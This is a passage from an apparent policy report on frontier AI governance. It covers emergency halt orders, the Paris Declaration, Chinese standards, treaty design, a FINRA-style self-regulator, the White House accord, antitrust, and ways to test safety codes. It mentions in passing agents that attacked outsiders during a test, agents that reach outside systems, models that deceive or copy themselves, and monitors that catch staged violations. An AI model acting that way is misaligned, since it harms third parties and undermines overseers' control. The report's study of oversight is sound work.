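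In emergencies the standards did not foresee, a named senior official could immediately halt the development, internal use or release of a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. If it did, the order would stay in force while judges considered the case, up to a fixed time limit. The judges could uphold it only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Compared with current practice, the company would learn the reason for the order and could contest it within days.

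The government could not meet that test if the only problem was a lack of evidence about how a model behaves when unobserved. The ordinary standards would have to cover that case, and ARI does say that when people disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should halt until someone resolves the dispute.

ARI also proposes that the standards never fall below a level already set, so that companies can't lobby for weaker ones. Taken literally, such a rule would have stopped NIH from relaxing its recombinant DNA guidelines. ARI partly addresses this problem by allowing technical requirements to loosen as safety science advances, provided the public's margin of safety doesn't shrink, but the statute would need to state this exception clearly.

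The blueprint's biggest assumption is that the government can carry out the examinations from the first day. ARI argues that the government must do so because no healthy market in private verification exists yet, and it asks for dedicated funding and special hiring powers. Without them, a centre with $10 million a year would be inspecting some of the richest companies in the world.

### Nine governments in Paris

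A national law applies only within that country, so a model that one country forbids can be trained in another. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

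The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, drawing on existing frameworks. They accepted that everyone in the industry is accountable according to their role, and promised to share information on incidents and early warnings. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to set up a public repository, which might hold test methods and benchmarking tools as well as results. This may be the most useful promise in the document, because any country could then compare tests without running them all.

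The promises vary in firmness, depending on the verb. Developers "commit" to disclosing what their models can do and the risks they know of, and to having ways of shutting models down, even during training and internal use. They only "recognize the importance" of real-time monitoring and protected reporting lines for their own researchers. They support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in line with existing arrangements. The signatories recognise the value of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperating over incidents would help.

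The declaration's strongest sentence commits them to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. Its force depends on whether such standards exist. Nine days after Britain signed, its MPs reported that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The declaration contains no deadlines, thresholds or penalties, so a company that broke its commitment would face only embarrassment.

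The declaration therefore establishes a shared list of subjects and a way to compare results, but setting limits and obeying them remain voluntary. It would be more useful if each government passed a law making the declaration's sentence about compliance binding.

### What China has written

China has rules that are more binding than the declaration, though they mostly address other issues. Since 2023, companies there have had to put public generative AI services through an official security assessment if the services could influence opinion. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, which also wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, issued requirements for these services with pass marks. A company must test its model on at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should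 refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Authorities later turned the requirements into a national standard.

These tests mostly cover content, including political content that the government forbids, and don't test whether a model could break into a power grid. Still, they show that a state can put numbers in a standard and have them affect the decision to release a model, which no Western framework for frontier AI has yet done.

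For catastrophic risks, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* is the closest Chinese counterpart to the company frameworks. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published it in July 2025. It uses much the same if-then rule that Western specialists have arrived at, with two kinds of threshold. After a "yellow line", which is an early warning, the developer strengthens its safeguards and limits deployment. After a "red line", which marks an intolerable risk, the developer suspends development or deployment. The framework covers familiar dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, and AI that deceives people or copies itself.

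The Shanghai framework is voluntary, and so is the third version of the government committee's framework, which includes principles for grading AI risks. If the committee turned those principles into a national standard with pass marks, China would have something close to a binding hazard scale. Outsiders would still need to know whether officials applied it to the models that mattered most to the state.

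### A treaty that waits for the others

Governments, like companies, may be willing to hold back a dangerous system only if their rivals do too. A conditional agreement is meant to solve this problem by setting out in advance what each party will do once some condition is met.

A treaty could make a pause conditional on danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require strict oversight of training above a computing threshold. An international network of AI institutes would oversee audits of the models, their security and their developers' governance, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Governments that think the danger is exaggerated might sign this more readily than an immediate halt, because they would expect the pause never to come. The drafters would still have to define an unacceptable risk,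 and a country that was ahead in AI at the time of an audit would have a strong incentive to dispute the result.

The condition can also be which countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, was to take effect once at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. An AI treaty could similarly take effect once the countries holding, say, 90% of the most advanced chips had ratified it, so no country would have to act first.

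A strict ratification requirement can also keep a treaty from taking effect. The nuclear test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and thirty years later some still haven't. An AI treaty would need both the United States and China, so either could block it by delaying.

The parties would also have to be able to detect cheating, and how hard that is depends on where they set the threshold. Suppose an advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need 100,000 such chips for 29 days, and the electricity use alone would be hard to hide. A run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations proposed in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would need only 1,000 chips for the same time, and those would fit in an ordinary data centre. A lower threshold gives more protection against an unexpectedly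 dangerous model, but it requires inspectors to keep track of far more chips.

Counting chips would not reveal whether a country was running its AI agents without safeguards or had discovered a way to train a dangerous model with much less computing. To find out, governments would have to rely partly on goodwill or whistleblowers. They would also need a plan for open weights published before the treaty took effect.

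The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention in 2027, when it chairs the G20, which includes the United States and China. A full treaty in a year would be very fast, so incident warnings are a more realistic first subject. Negotiators could start from the American agencies' definition of a control incident.

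## Could AI companies set it under public supervision?

Frontier AI companies have the models, the records of how those models behave, and most of the people who know how to test them. Any strict rule would also cost them money. A self-regulatory organisation is meant to use their knowledge without relying on their good intentions. Its members fund it and help write its rules, while a government agency supervises it and can overrule it.

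In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Thomas argues that such a body could write rules faster and more expertly than a government agency. It could also afford good AI engineers, who cost about $1 million a year each. Two hundred of them would cost twenty times the annual budget of the Commerce Department's AI centre. Thomas accepts that Congress could let an agency charge the industry, pay those salaries and skip the usual slow procedures, but thinks it never does so in practice. That is slightly too strong, since American bank regulators already charge banks for supervision and pay their staff more than most of the civil service, though far less than $1 million.

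The obvious objection is that the companies would write weak rules, or rules that mainly hurt others. Their earlier joint promises are not very reassuring. In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, including attacking their own models to find flaws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the commitments would last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* welcomed them but found them vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines.

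Even some AI company leaders have warned governments not to leave the job to the companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the G7 summit in June 2026, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).

### How FINRA works

The usual model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private non-profit organisation that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerages. The law generally requires firms that trade securities for the public to be members, so they can't escape a rule by resigning. Members fund FINRA through fees, and it receives no tax money.

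Suppose FINRA wants to stop brokers from pushing a risky kind of bond on retired people. Its staff draft a rule, usually ask for comments, and take it to the board. If the board agrees, FINRA files the rule with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA. The SEC publishes the rule for comment and decides whether to approve it. An approved rule binds every member with the force of law. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules, though Thomas notes that the SEC rarely edits them.

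FINRA's examiners then go through brokerages' records. If they find a firm still pushing the bonds, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it, and expulsion would end its business with the public. The firm can contest the case before a hearing panel, then appeal within FINRA, to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also examines FINRA and can punish it for failing to enforce its own rules. Congress has used similar arrangements for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

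FINRA's record is mixed. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a former head of enforcement who considers its fines too low and says some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a few million dollars now and then than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year. A consulting firm that works on securities lawsuits counted at least 13 that deserved the label.

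The SEC reported the most serious failure in 1996, when it found that FINRA's predecessor had neglected its oversight of the Nasdaq stock market and that dealers there had unduly influenced its regulatory work. The SEC made the predecessor accept 14 undertakings, including independent public representation in its governance. FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, plus the chief executive, but its chair is a brokerage executive, Scott Curtis of Raymond James, whom the board re-elected in July (Randall, *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*, 2026).

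On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) gives FINRA's reasons: its predecessor gave up Nasdaq in 2006, which removed one conflict of interest, and professional staff now control enforcement decisions. But on the smallest board the plan allows, with 13 seats, seven industry governors could outvote the five public governors and the chief executive together. Anyone copying FINRA for AI should probably put the public majority in a statute, so that the members and a friendly supervisor can't remove it together.

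### What Hassabis proposed

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA. The companies would fund it, independent members would hold a majority on its board, and the federal government would oversee it. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he wanted it running before the end of the year and able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

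Whether a company counts as a frontier lab would depend on what its models can do. The body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that reached them would be covered, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. This avoids the main weakness of computing thresholds, which miss small but dangerous models. But a developer might not know whether the rules apply until it has trained the model, so the body would need to set some obligations that begin earlier.

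At first, labs would voluntarily share a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Under that wording, a lab could comply by sharing its model the day before release. Kahn describes the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much better rule. Either way, the timing depends on the release date, so a lab could use the model internally for months before it is tested.

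Hassabis wrote that once the testing had proved "effective and robust", a formal requirement "could quickly follow", and models would have to pass before deployment in the United States. He gave no date or criterion for making that change, so a lab that disliked compulsory testing would have a reason to keep finding faults with the voluntary version. Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but asked for a precise roadmap to mandatory testing and for independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

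Thomas had already proposed an AI version of FINRA in April. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal oversight, and Google's plan used the FINRA structure under the name "FARO". OpenAI's blueprint came out the day after the executive order on frontier models (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a government agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models.

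Hassabis's version drew unusually wide support. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, thought it better than direct government control. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, with the SEC as supervisor (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026).

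### Six members instead of three thousand

FINRA can expel a brokerage without losing much of its budget. An AI body might have only half a dozen important members, and if they shared its costs equally, expelling one would cut its funding by a sixth. Thomas would avoid this by charging companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. That helps, although Google is both a developer and a large seller of computing power.

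Thomas would initially admit developers that have trained a model using at least 10²⁶ operations. The supervisor would control this threshold, because existing members could otherwise set it to suit themselves. Members would elect the industry governors, and there would be two or three more independent governors than industry governors. A new independent governor would need majority support from each group of governors. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but this rule would also let the industry governors block anyone they expected to be troublesome.

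The body would have little reason to keep improving its rules. Thomas points out that its best strategy would be to satisfy the statute once and then stop. He proposes letting the supervisor demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the body's response is inadequate. This threat could work well because members would rather draft the rules themselves. But it is credible only if the supervisor can write a competent rule, and a large part of the case for self-regulation is that the government lacks people who can.

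This problem affects the choice of supervisor too. The SEC knows how to oversee self-regulatory bodies but can't judge tests for cyber or biological threats. Thomas would build a new supervisor around the Commerce Department's AI centre. That was a reasonable choice in July, but the centre has since struggled to keep a leader, and it would need far more money and staff. He doesn't expect any agency to be independent of the president, who can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will. He therefore relies on the organisation's own board to resist political pressure.

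Foreign companies would have to follow the rules without a vote on them. For open-weight models, the supervisor could keep a register of versions that had passed publicly funded tests. A company offering such a model would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas expects this to work better for businesses than for individuals, who could still download an unregistered model. Kahn adds that rules about commercial release would not cover a model that another country built for its own military.

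### Five questions for any such body

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a body like FINRA is a reasonable idea but raise five questions about its design. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published the article on its website nine days after Hassabis's proposal.

| Question | The difficulty | Their suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Companies would pay for their own assessment, as bond issuers paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. | No industry money for deciding what "safe" means |
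| National security | Test results could help an attacker, and access to every lab's unreleased models would attract spies. | A small group with security clearance, and separate public, confidential and classified findings |
| Legitimacy | Allies may not accept an American body funded by industry, and the public also worries about jobs and privacy. | Seats for allied governments and public interest groups, with protected funding to assess effects on rights |
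| Access and talent | Companies decide what evaluators see, one release at a time, and employ most of the experts. | Multiyear agreements that tie funding to access, including to internal models, and a proper career in evaluation |
| Measurement | Tests go out of date, and models change after passing them. | Certify processes and continuous monitoring, and call early results provisional |

Hassabis's plan partly addresses the first two. The board would have an independent majority, and government agencies and laboratories would help with tests that involve national security. The plan is weakest on measurement. The body would have at most 30 days to test a model, but even three and a half months of constant testing would barely be enough to show that the model met the limit calculated for a national blackout.

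The article's main remedy is to separate three jobs from the start. People with neutral funding would write the specifications, which define what counts as safe and as tested. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. For example, RAND could supply expertise in national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology could supply it in civil rights.

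An organisation built this way would be quite different from FINRA, which writes the rules, examines its members and punishes them. Separating rule-writing from evaluation still seems worthwhile, because an evaluator who depends on industry money can't please the industry by lowering a pass mark that somebody else controls. The main difficulty is finding neutral money, since Congress gives its own AI centre very little and private donors may have interests of their own in AI companies. The specification writers would also still need to consult the labs, which have seen more models fail than anyone else.

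In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...* (2026), Steele argues that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. For frontier AI, a self-regulator could write the technical procedures while a public authority sets the limits.

A Brookings article argues that any standards process the companies offer must include government and civil society and produce enforceable results, because a voluntary standard is "only a suggestion". It cites international rules on bank capital, which national regulators enforce. Central bank governors founded the Basel Committee, which writes those rules, in 1974; the article wrongly says that G7 leaders created it after the 2008 crisis. The committee did issue a new set of rules, Basel III, after the crisis. This history still supports the demand for enforcement, since an international committee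 with no power over banks can write effective standards if national authorities apply them. It is less encouraging about speed, because the committee had existed for more than thirty years when the crisis came.

### The accord that came instead

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page White House accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes it as a path towards self-regulation. The companies promised four layers of control over their frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

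The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Here are the four promises with the dates that the White House then published:

| Promise | Date | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026, and have "minimum internal standards" in place by 31 January 2027 | What the standards must contain |
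| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a training run or a release |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, and what criteria to apply |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | What follows if it finds a failure |

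The promises resemble good practice in other industries, and an outside auditor reporting to independent directors could catch many problems. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the hiring deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December.

The biggest gap is in the "minimum internal standards". In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the controls should ensure that models do not access digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways", but it did not specify how reliable the controls must be. One company could require a monitor that misses fewer than 1% of staged violations, while another could require only that a monitor exist. It is also unclear whether all six companies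 will adopt the same minimum. If each writes its own, the standards may add little to their existing frameworks.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They resemble a self-regulatory organisation, but without compulsory membership, penalties or a supervisor with legal power over their rules. The group could still become a real one. In October, Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, might let industry leaders set one up. The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it until about 12 February to settle how the government should handle AI. Its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan's earlier article, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). None of the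 December dates was for creating the body that Hassabis had wanted by the end of the year.

Existing law may give the promises some indirect force. On 3 December the Justice Department announced guidance that federal prosecutors will use to judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that officials emphasised controls on agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing. A company under investigation would have a reason to show that it had these measures in place, but prosecutors normally get involved after something has gone wrong.

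Stock exchanges are another option, since they too regulate their members under SEC supervision. The small Long-Term Stock Exchange has asked the SEC to approve standards that would require annual independent examinations and public reports on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards (Traders Magazine, *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC*, 2026). These would be more open than the accord's audits. Companies could presumably avoid the standards by listing their shares elsewhere, unless the larger exchanges adopted similar ones.

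### Safety agreements and antitrust law

American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and private plaintiffs who prove such an agreement can collect three times their losses. Safety is not an automatic defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had stopped its members from competing on price, although the society argued that cheap bids would endanger the public.

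The legal risk to AI companies depends on what they agree to do. If two labs share a way of testing monitors, their customers lose nothing. If they agree on minimum tests before a release, they may delay a product a little. If they agree not to train models beyond a certain ability, or to pause together, customers get weaker products than competition would have given them. Such an agreement looks like a cartel even if it prevents a disaster, but it is also the kind that might matter most for safety.

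On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business is now called. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). This looks hard to prove, since several executives can favour a slowdown without having agreed on one. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep limits on AI development off the agenda when the accord's signatories meet.

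Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published experts' views on the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could come quickly, because the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, helps lead the task force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Companies would then know which talks the government considers acceptable, but customers could still sue, as they did in September.

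Antitrust law's special treatment of standard-setting covers the standards organisation but not the companies taking part. Thomas therefore wants Congress to create an exception for safety coordination. In the meantime, he suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability.

A government could avoid much of the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, since companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. If companies write the rules, active supervision can protect them. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because the SEC had the power to supervise them. That ruling protected an agreement among brokers on what to charge investors. An exception for AI should be narrower,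 covering only agreements that a supervisor has approved as a response to a stated danger and excluding any agreement on prices or on keeping out new competitors.

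## How would anyone know that the guidance was adequate?

Asking whether a safety code works may mean asking whether developers comply with it, whether compliance reduces harm, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The sample clause, for example, requires a developer to stage 300 violations and catch them all. An inspector could confirm compliance from the signed results. To learn whether the clause reduces harm, someone would have to compare how often agents do forbidden things when the clause is in force and when it isn't. Even if the clause halved that rate, the remaining risk could still be ten times what the public would accept.

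Researchers and investigators studying written methods in other fields have often found a good answer to one of these questions alongside a bad answer to another.

### A checklist in eight hospitals, then in a hundred

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared about 3,700 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with about 4,000 treated afterwards, in eight hospitals from Seattle to rural Tanzania. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. Britain's health service began a national programme within weeks of the paper's publication.

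Ontario then made its hospitals publicly report how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance, and complications barely changed. The odds of dying might have fallen by as much as 20% or risen by as much as 3%. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but it would be far smaller than the halving in the first study.

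One explanation is that the Ontario hospitals used the checklist less well than the first eight hospitals, each of which had a local leader, support from management and a trained, full-time data collector. Ontario required no formal team training, and its hospitals reported their own compliance, which was never below 98% after June 2010. In an editorial, the surgeon Lucian Leape doubted such high self-reported figures. In a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. Even in the successful study, teams carried out all six basic safety measures for just 57% of patients, up from 34%. That measure differs from Ontario's, but it suggests that accurate compliance figures can look worse than unreliable ones.

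The other explanation is that the checklist never worked as well as the first study suggested. That study had no control group, and staff knew someone was watching them. In its four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. Urbach and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. Both explanations are reasons for caution about a pilot in which one enthusiastic AI company tries out a new rule.

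### Inspections chosen by lottery

California provides better evidence, because from 1996 to 2006 its workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, with no detectable loss of sales or jobs. Both groups had to obey the same rules, so the study measured the effect of adding inspections to those rules.

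The researchers used insurance claims rather than the firms' own injury logs because inspections were less likely to distort the claims. Levine (2012) explained to a congressional subcommittee that inspectors often make firms keep better records, so an inspection can seem to cause injuries. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the federal safety agency fined a few plants for poor record-keeping.

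Levine also criticised the evidence for a federal scheme that recognises exemplary workplaces. Its members have low injury rates, but a firm needs a low rate to join. If 100 average firms adopted the scheme's methods and the methods did nothing, some firms would still have fewer injuries by luck, and only those would qualify. The members would then look as if the methods had made them safer. Similarly, if AI developers needed clean records to get a certificate, those records would not show that the certified methods worked.

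The size of the benefit from inspections is less certain than the California result suggests. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each federal inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years, and estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better. But Arnold Ventures, which funded research on the federal programme, reports a fall of only 3% to 4% from the analysis the researchers had specified in advance. That result narrowly missed statistical significance, even with 13,251 workplaces. About a quarter of the workplaces not chosen had an inspection within three years anyway, which probably hid part of the effect.

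### A compliant aircraft

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, pointed out that a "compliant airplane" had crashed twice. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general also concluded that Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had followed the established certification process.

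Boeing employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. By 2016 they were responsible for 87% of the certification work, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. In a company survey that year, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived "undue pressure".

Four of the delegated employees also knew about a simulator test that the FAA did not know about. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that any of the four had told the FAA, and the rules did not require Boeing to disclose the test.

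Boeing also benefited from how it described the software. In 2013 its staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. The inspector general found that the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in existing aircraft models. AI developers will be similarly tempted to present a new model as an update wherever a code requires less for updates, as the EU's code can for outside evaluation.

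A single failure doesn't show how often delegation goes wrong, and the inspector general noted that the FAA had historically maintained an excellent safety record. Still, the FAA did not trust the old arrangement with the repair. HSToday reports that the agency itself checked whether the design changes met the rules. Even then, Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times. In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX, but it has since let Boeing resume.

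### Why nobody can study catastrophes this way

Hospitals and factories have enough deaths and injuries for researchers to measure whether a safety code reduces them. Suppose instead that a society faces a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an AI catastrophe, and that a new code halves it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to see about 68 catastrophes, roughly 45 without the code and 23 with it. That would take about 450,000 years of observation without the code and another 450,000 with it.

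Frontier AI has too few developers for a useful comparison between firms. But each developer runs many agents, so researchers could apply a monitoring rule to a randomly chosen half of one company's agent tasks and count unauthorised actions in both halves. This would show whether the rule reduces common failures, but not whether it prevents rare ones, which may have different causes.

### Six tests of a code

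Since nobody can count the catastrophes a code prevents, reviewers have to examine the code itself. The experience of other fields suggests six tests:

1. **It covers every stage where harm can arise.** Reviewers can take a list of real incidents and ask which clause applied at the moment each one began. AISI's agents attacked outsiders during a test, and the Hugging Face incident arose during development. A code that begins at release would have missed both.
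2. **Two competent assessors reach the same verdict.** Two teams receive the same evidence and judge it without conferring. If they often disagree, a developer can choose the friendlier one.
3. **It can fail a model that someone wants to release.** Reviewers can apply the code to past models, including some that later proved dangerous, and see whether it would have stopped any. If every model passes, either they were all safe or the code demands too little.
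4. **It is hard to satisfy without being safe.** A hostile team tries to get an unsafe system through, as security testers try to break into a network. They could copy Boeing's relabelling or report their own compliance as 98%. The writers then close whatever gaps the team finds.
5. **Someone accountable set its limits.** The people who bear the risk need to know who chose the limit and have some way to challenge or replace them, such as an election or a court. Accountability doesn't make a limit right, but it makes a bad one easier to correct.
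6. **Its writers revise it faster than the systems change.** Reviewers can compare the time a revision takes with the time a test or safeguard stays useful. A three-year process may be quick enough for rules on record-keeping, but not for a list of cyber exercises. Each revision also needs published reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that without them outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening.

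Improving a code on one test can make it worse on another. For example, a fixed pass mark helps assessors agree but gives developers a target to train for, and revising the code quickly leaves less time for public scrutiny. A code could pass all six tests and still fail to cover a danger that nobody had imagined.

### The tests applied to OpenAI's framework

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good worked example because the company has applied it to a difficult case, the Astra model.

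| Test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Covers every stage | Partly | A model that is High but not Critical could already be at work inside the company before its safeguards are in place. |
| Same verdict | Partly | Assessors could probably agree on Astra's cyber ability, given its results on AISI's hardest network. They would have no common measure of whether the risk was "sufficiently" minimised. |
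| Can fail a model | Not shown | The text doesn't state what result would have blocked Astra's release. |
| Hard to satisfy without being safe | No | OpenAI judges its own safeguards, and adjusting its requirements because of a rival's release would do nothing to make its own model safer. |
| Accountable limits | No | The company chose the limits, and the public has no formal way to change them. |
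| Revised fast enough | No | OpenAI was still using the 2025 text in August 2026 and started rewriting it after the Hugging Face breach. |

The framework does best on recognising danger and worst on deciding what to do about it. This fits Stelling and colleagues' view that company frameworks are currently more useful for improving a firm's own practice than for holding it to account. The EU's code would do better on the third test, because the Commission can keep a model off the market, but little better on the fifth, because developers still propose their own risk tiers.

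### Evidence to gather in the meantime

Assessors could collect four kinds of indirect evidence without waiting for a disaster.

They could start with near misses, such as an agent that tries to reach an outside system and fails. The raw count is misleading because, as Levine noted, better reporting makes a company look worse. The company could correct for this by secretly staging some near misses and seeing how many its staff report. Suppose staff report 8 of 20 staged events and 30 real ones. That is a reporting rate of about 40%, which implies about 75 real events. A year later they report 16 of 20 staged events and 48 real ones, which implies about 60. Reports of real events have risen by 60%, while the estimated number of near misses has fallen by 20%. The estimate assumes that staged events are as easy to notice as real ones.

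The assessors need testing too. A supervisor could plant faults in the records they receive, such as a missing week of monitoring logs or results from an earlier version of the model, and reveal them afterwards so that nobody relies on false evidence. A test with 20 faults could identify a very poor assessor but not rank two good ones, because an assessor who found 18 of them might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

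Agreement between assessors is easy to overrate. If two assessors each pass 90% of models at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Statisticians therefore measure how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two assessors agree on 88% of models when they would agree on 82% by chance, κ is 0.06 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.33, which is only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Assessors who trained together may also agree because they overlook the same things, and testing them with planted faults could reveal that.

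Finally, developers and assessors could publish forecasts before a release and have someone else score them. For example, a company might forecast a 10% chance that someone outside the company will get past its biology filter within 90 days. The scorer could use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0, so lower is better. Suppose the company makes 50 forecasts of 10%, and 20 of the events occur. Its score is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by answering 50% every time. Regulators would then have good reason to distrust the company's other estimates. A good score would be less informative, because someone who is accurate about common events may still be badly wrong about a 1 in 10,000 catastrophe.

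### Could a weak code be worse than none?

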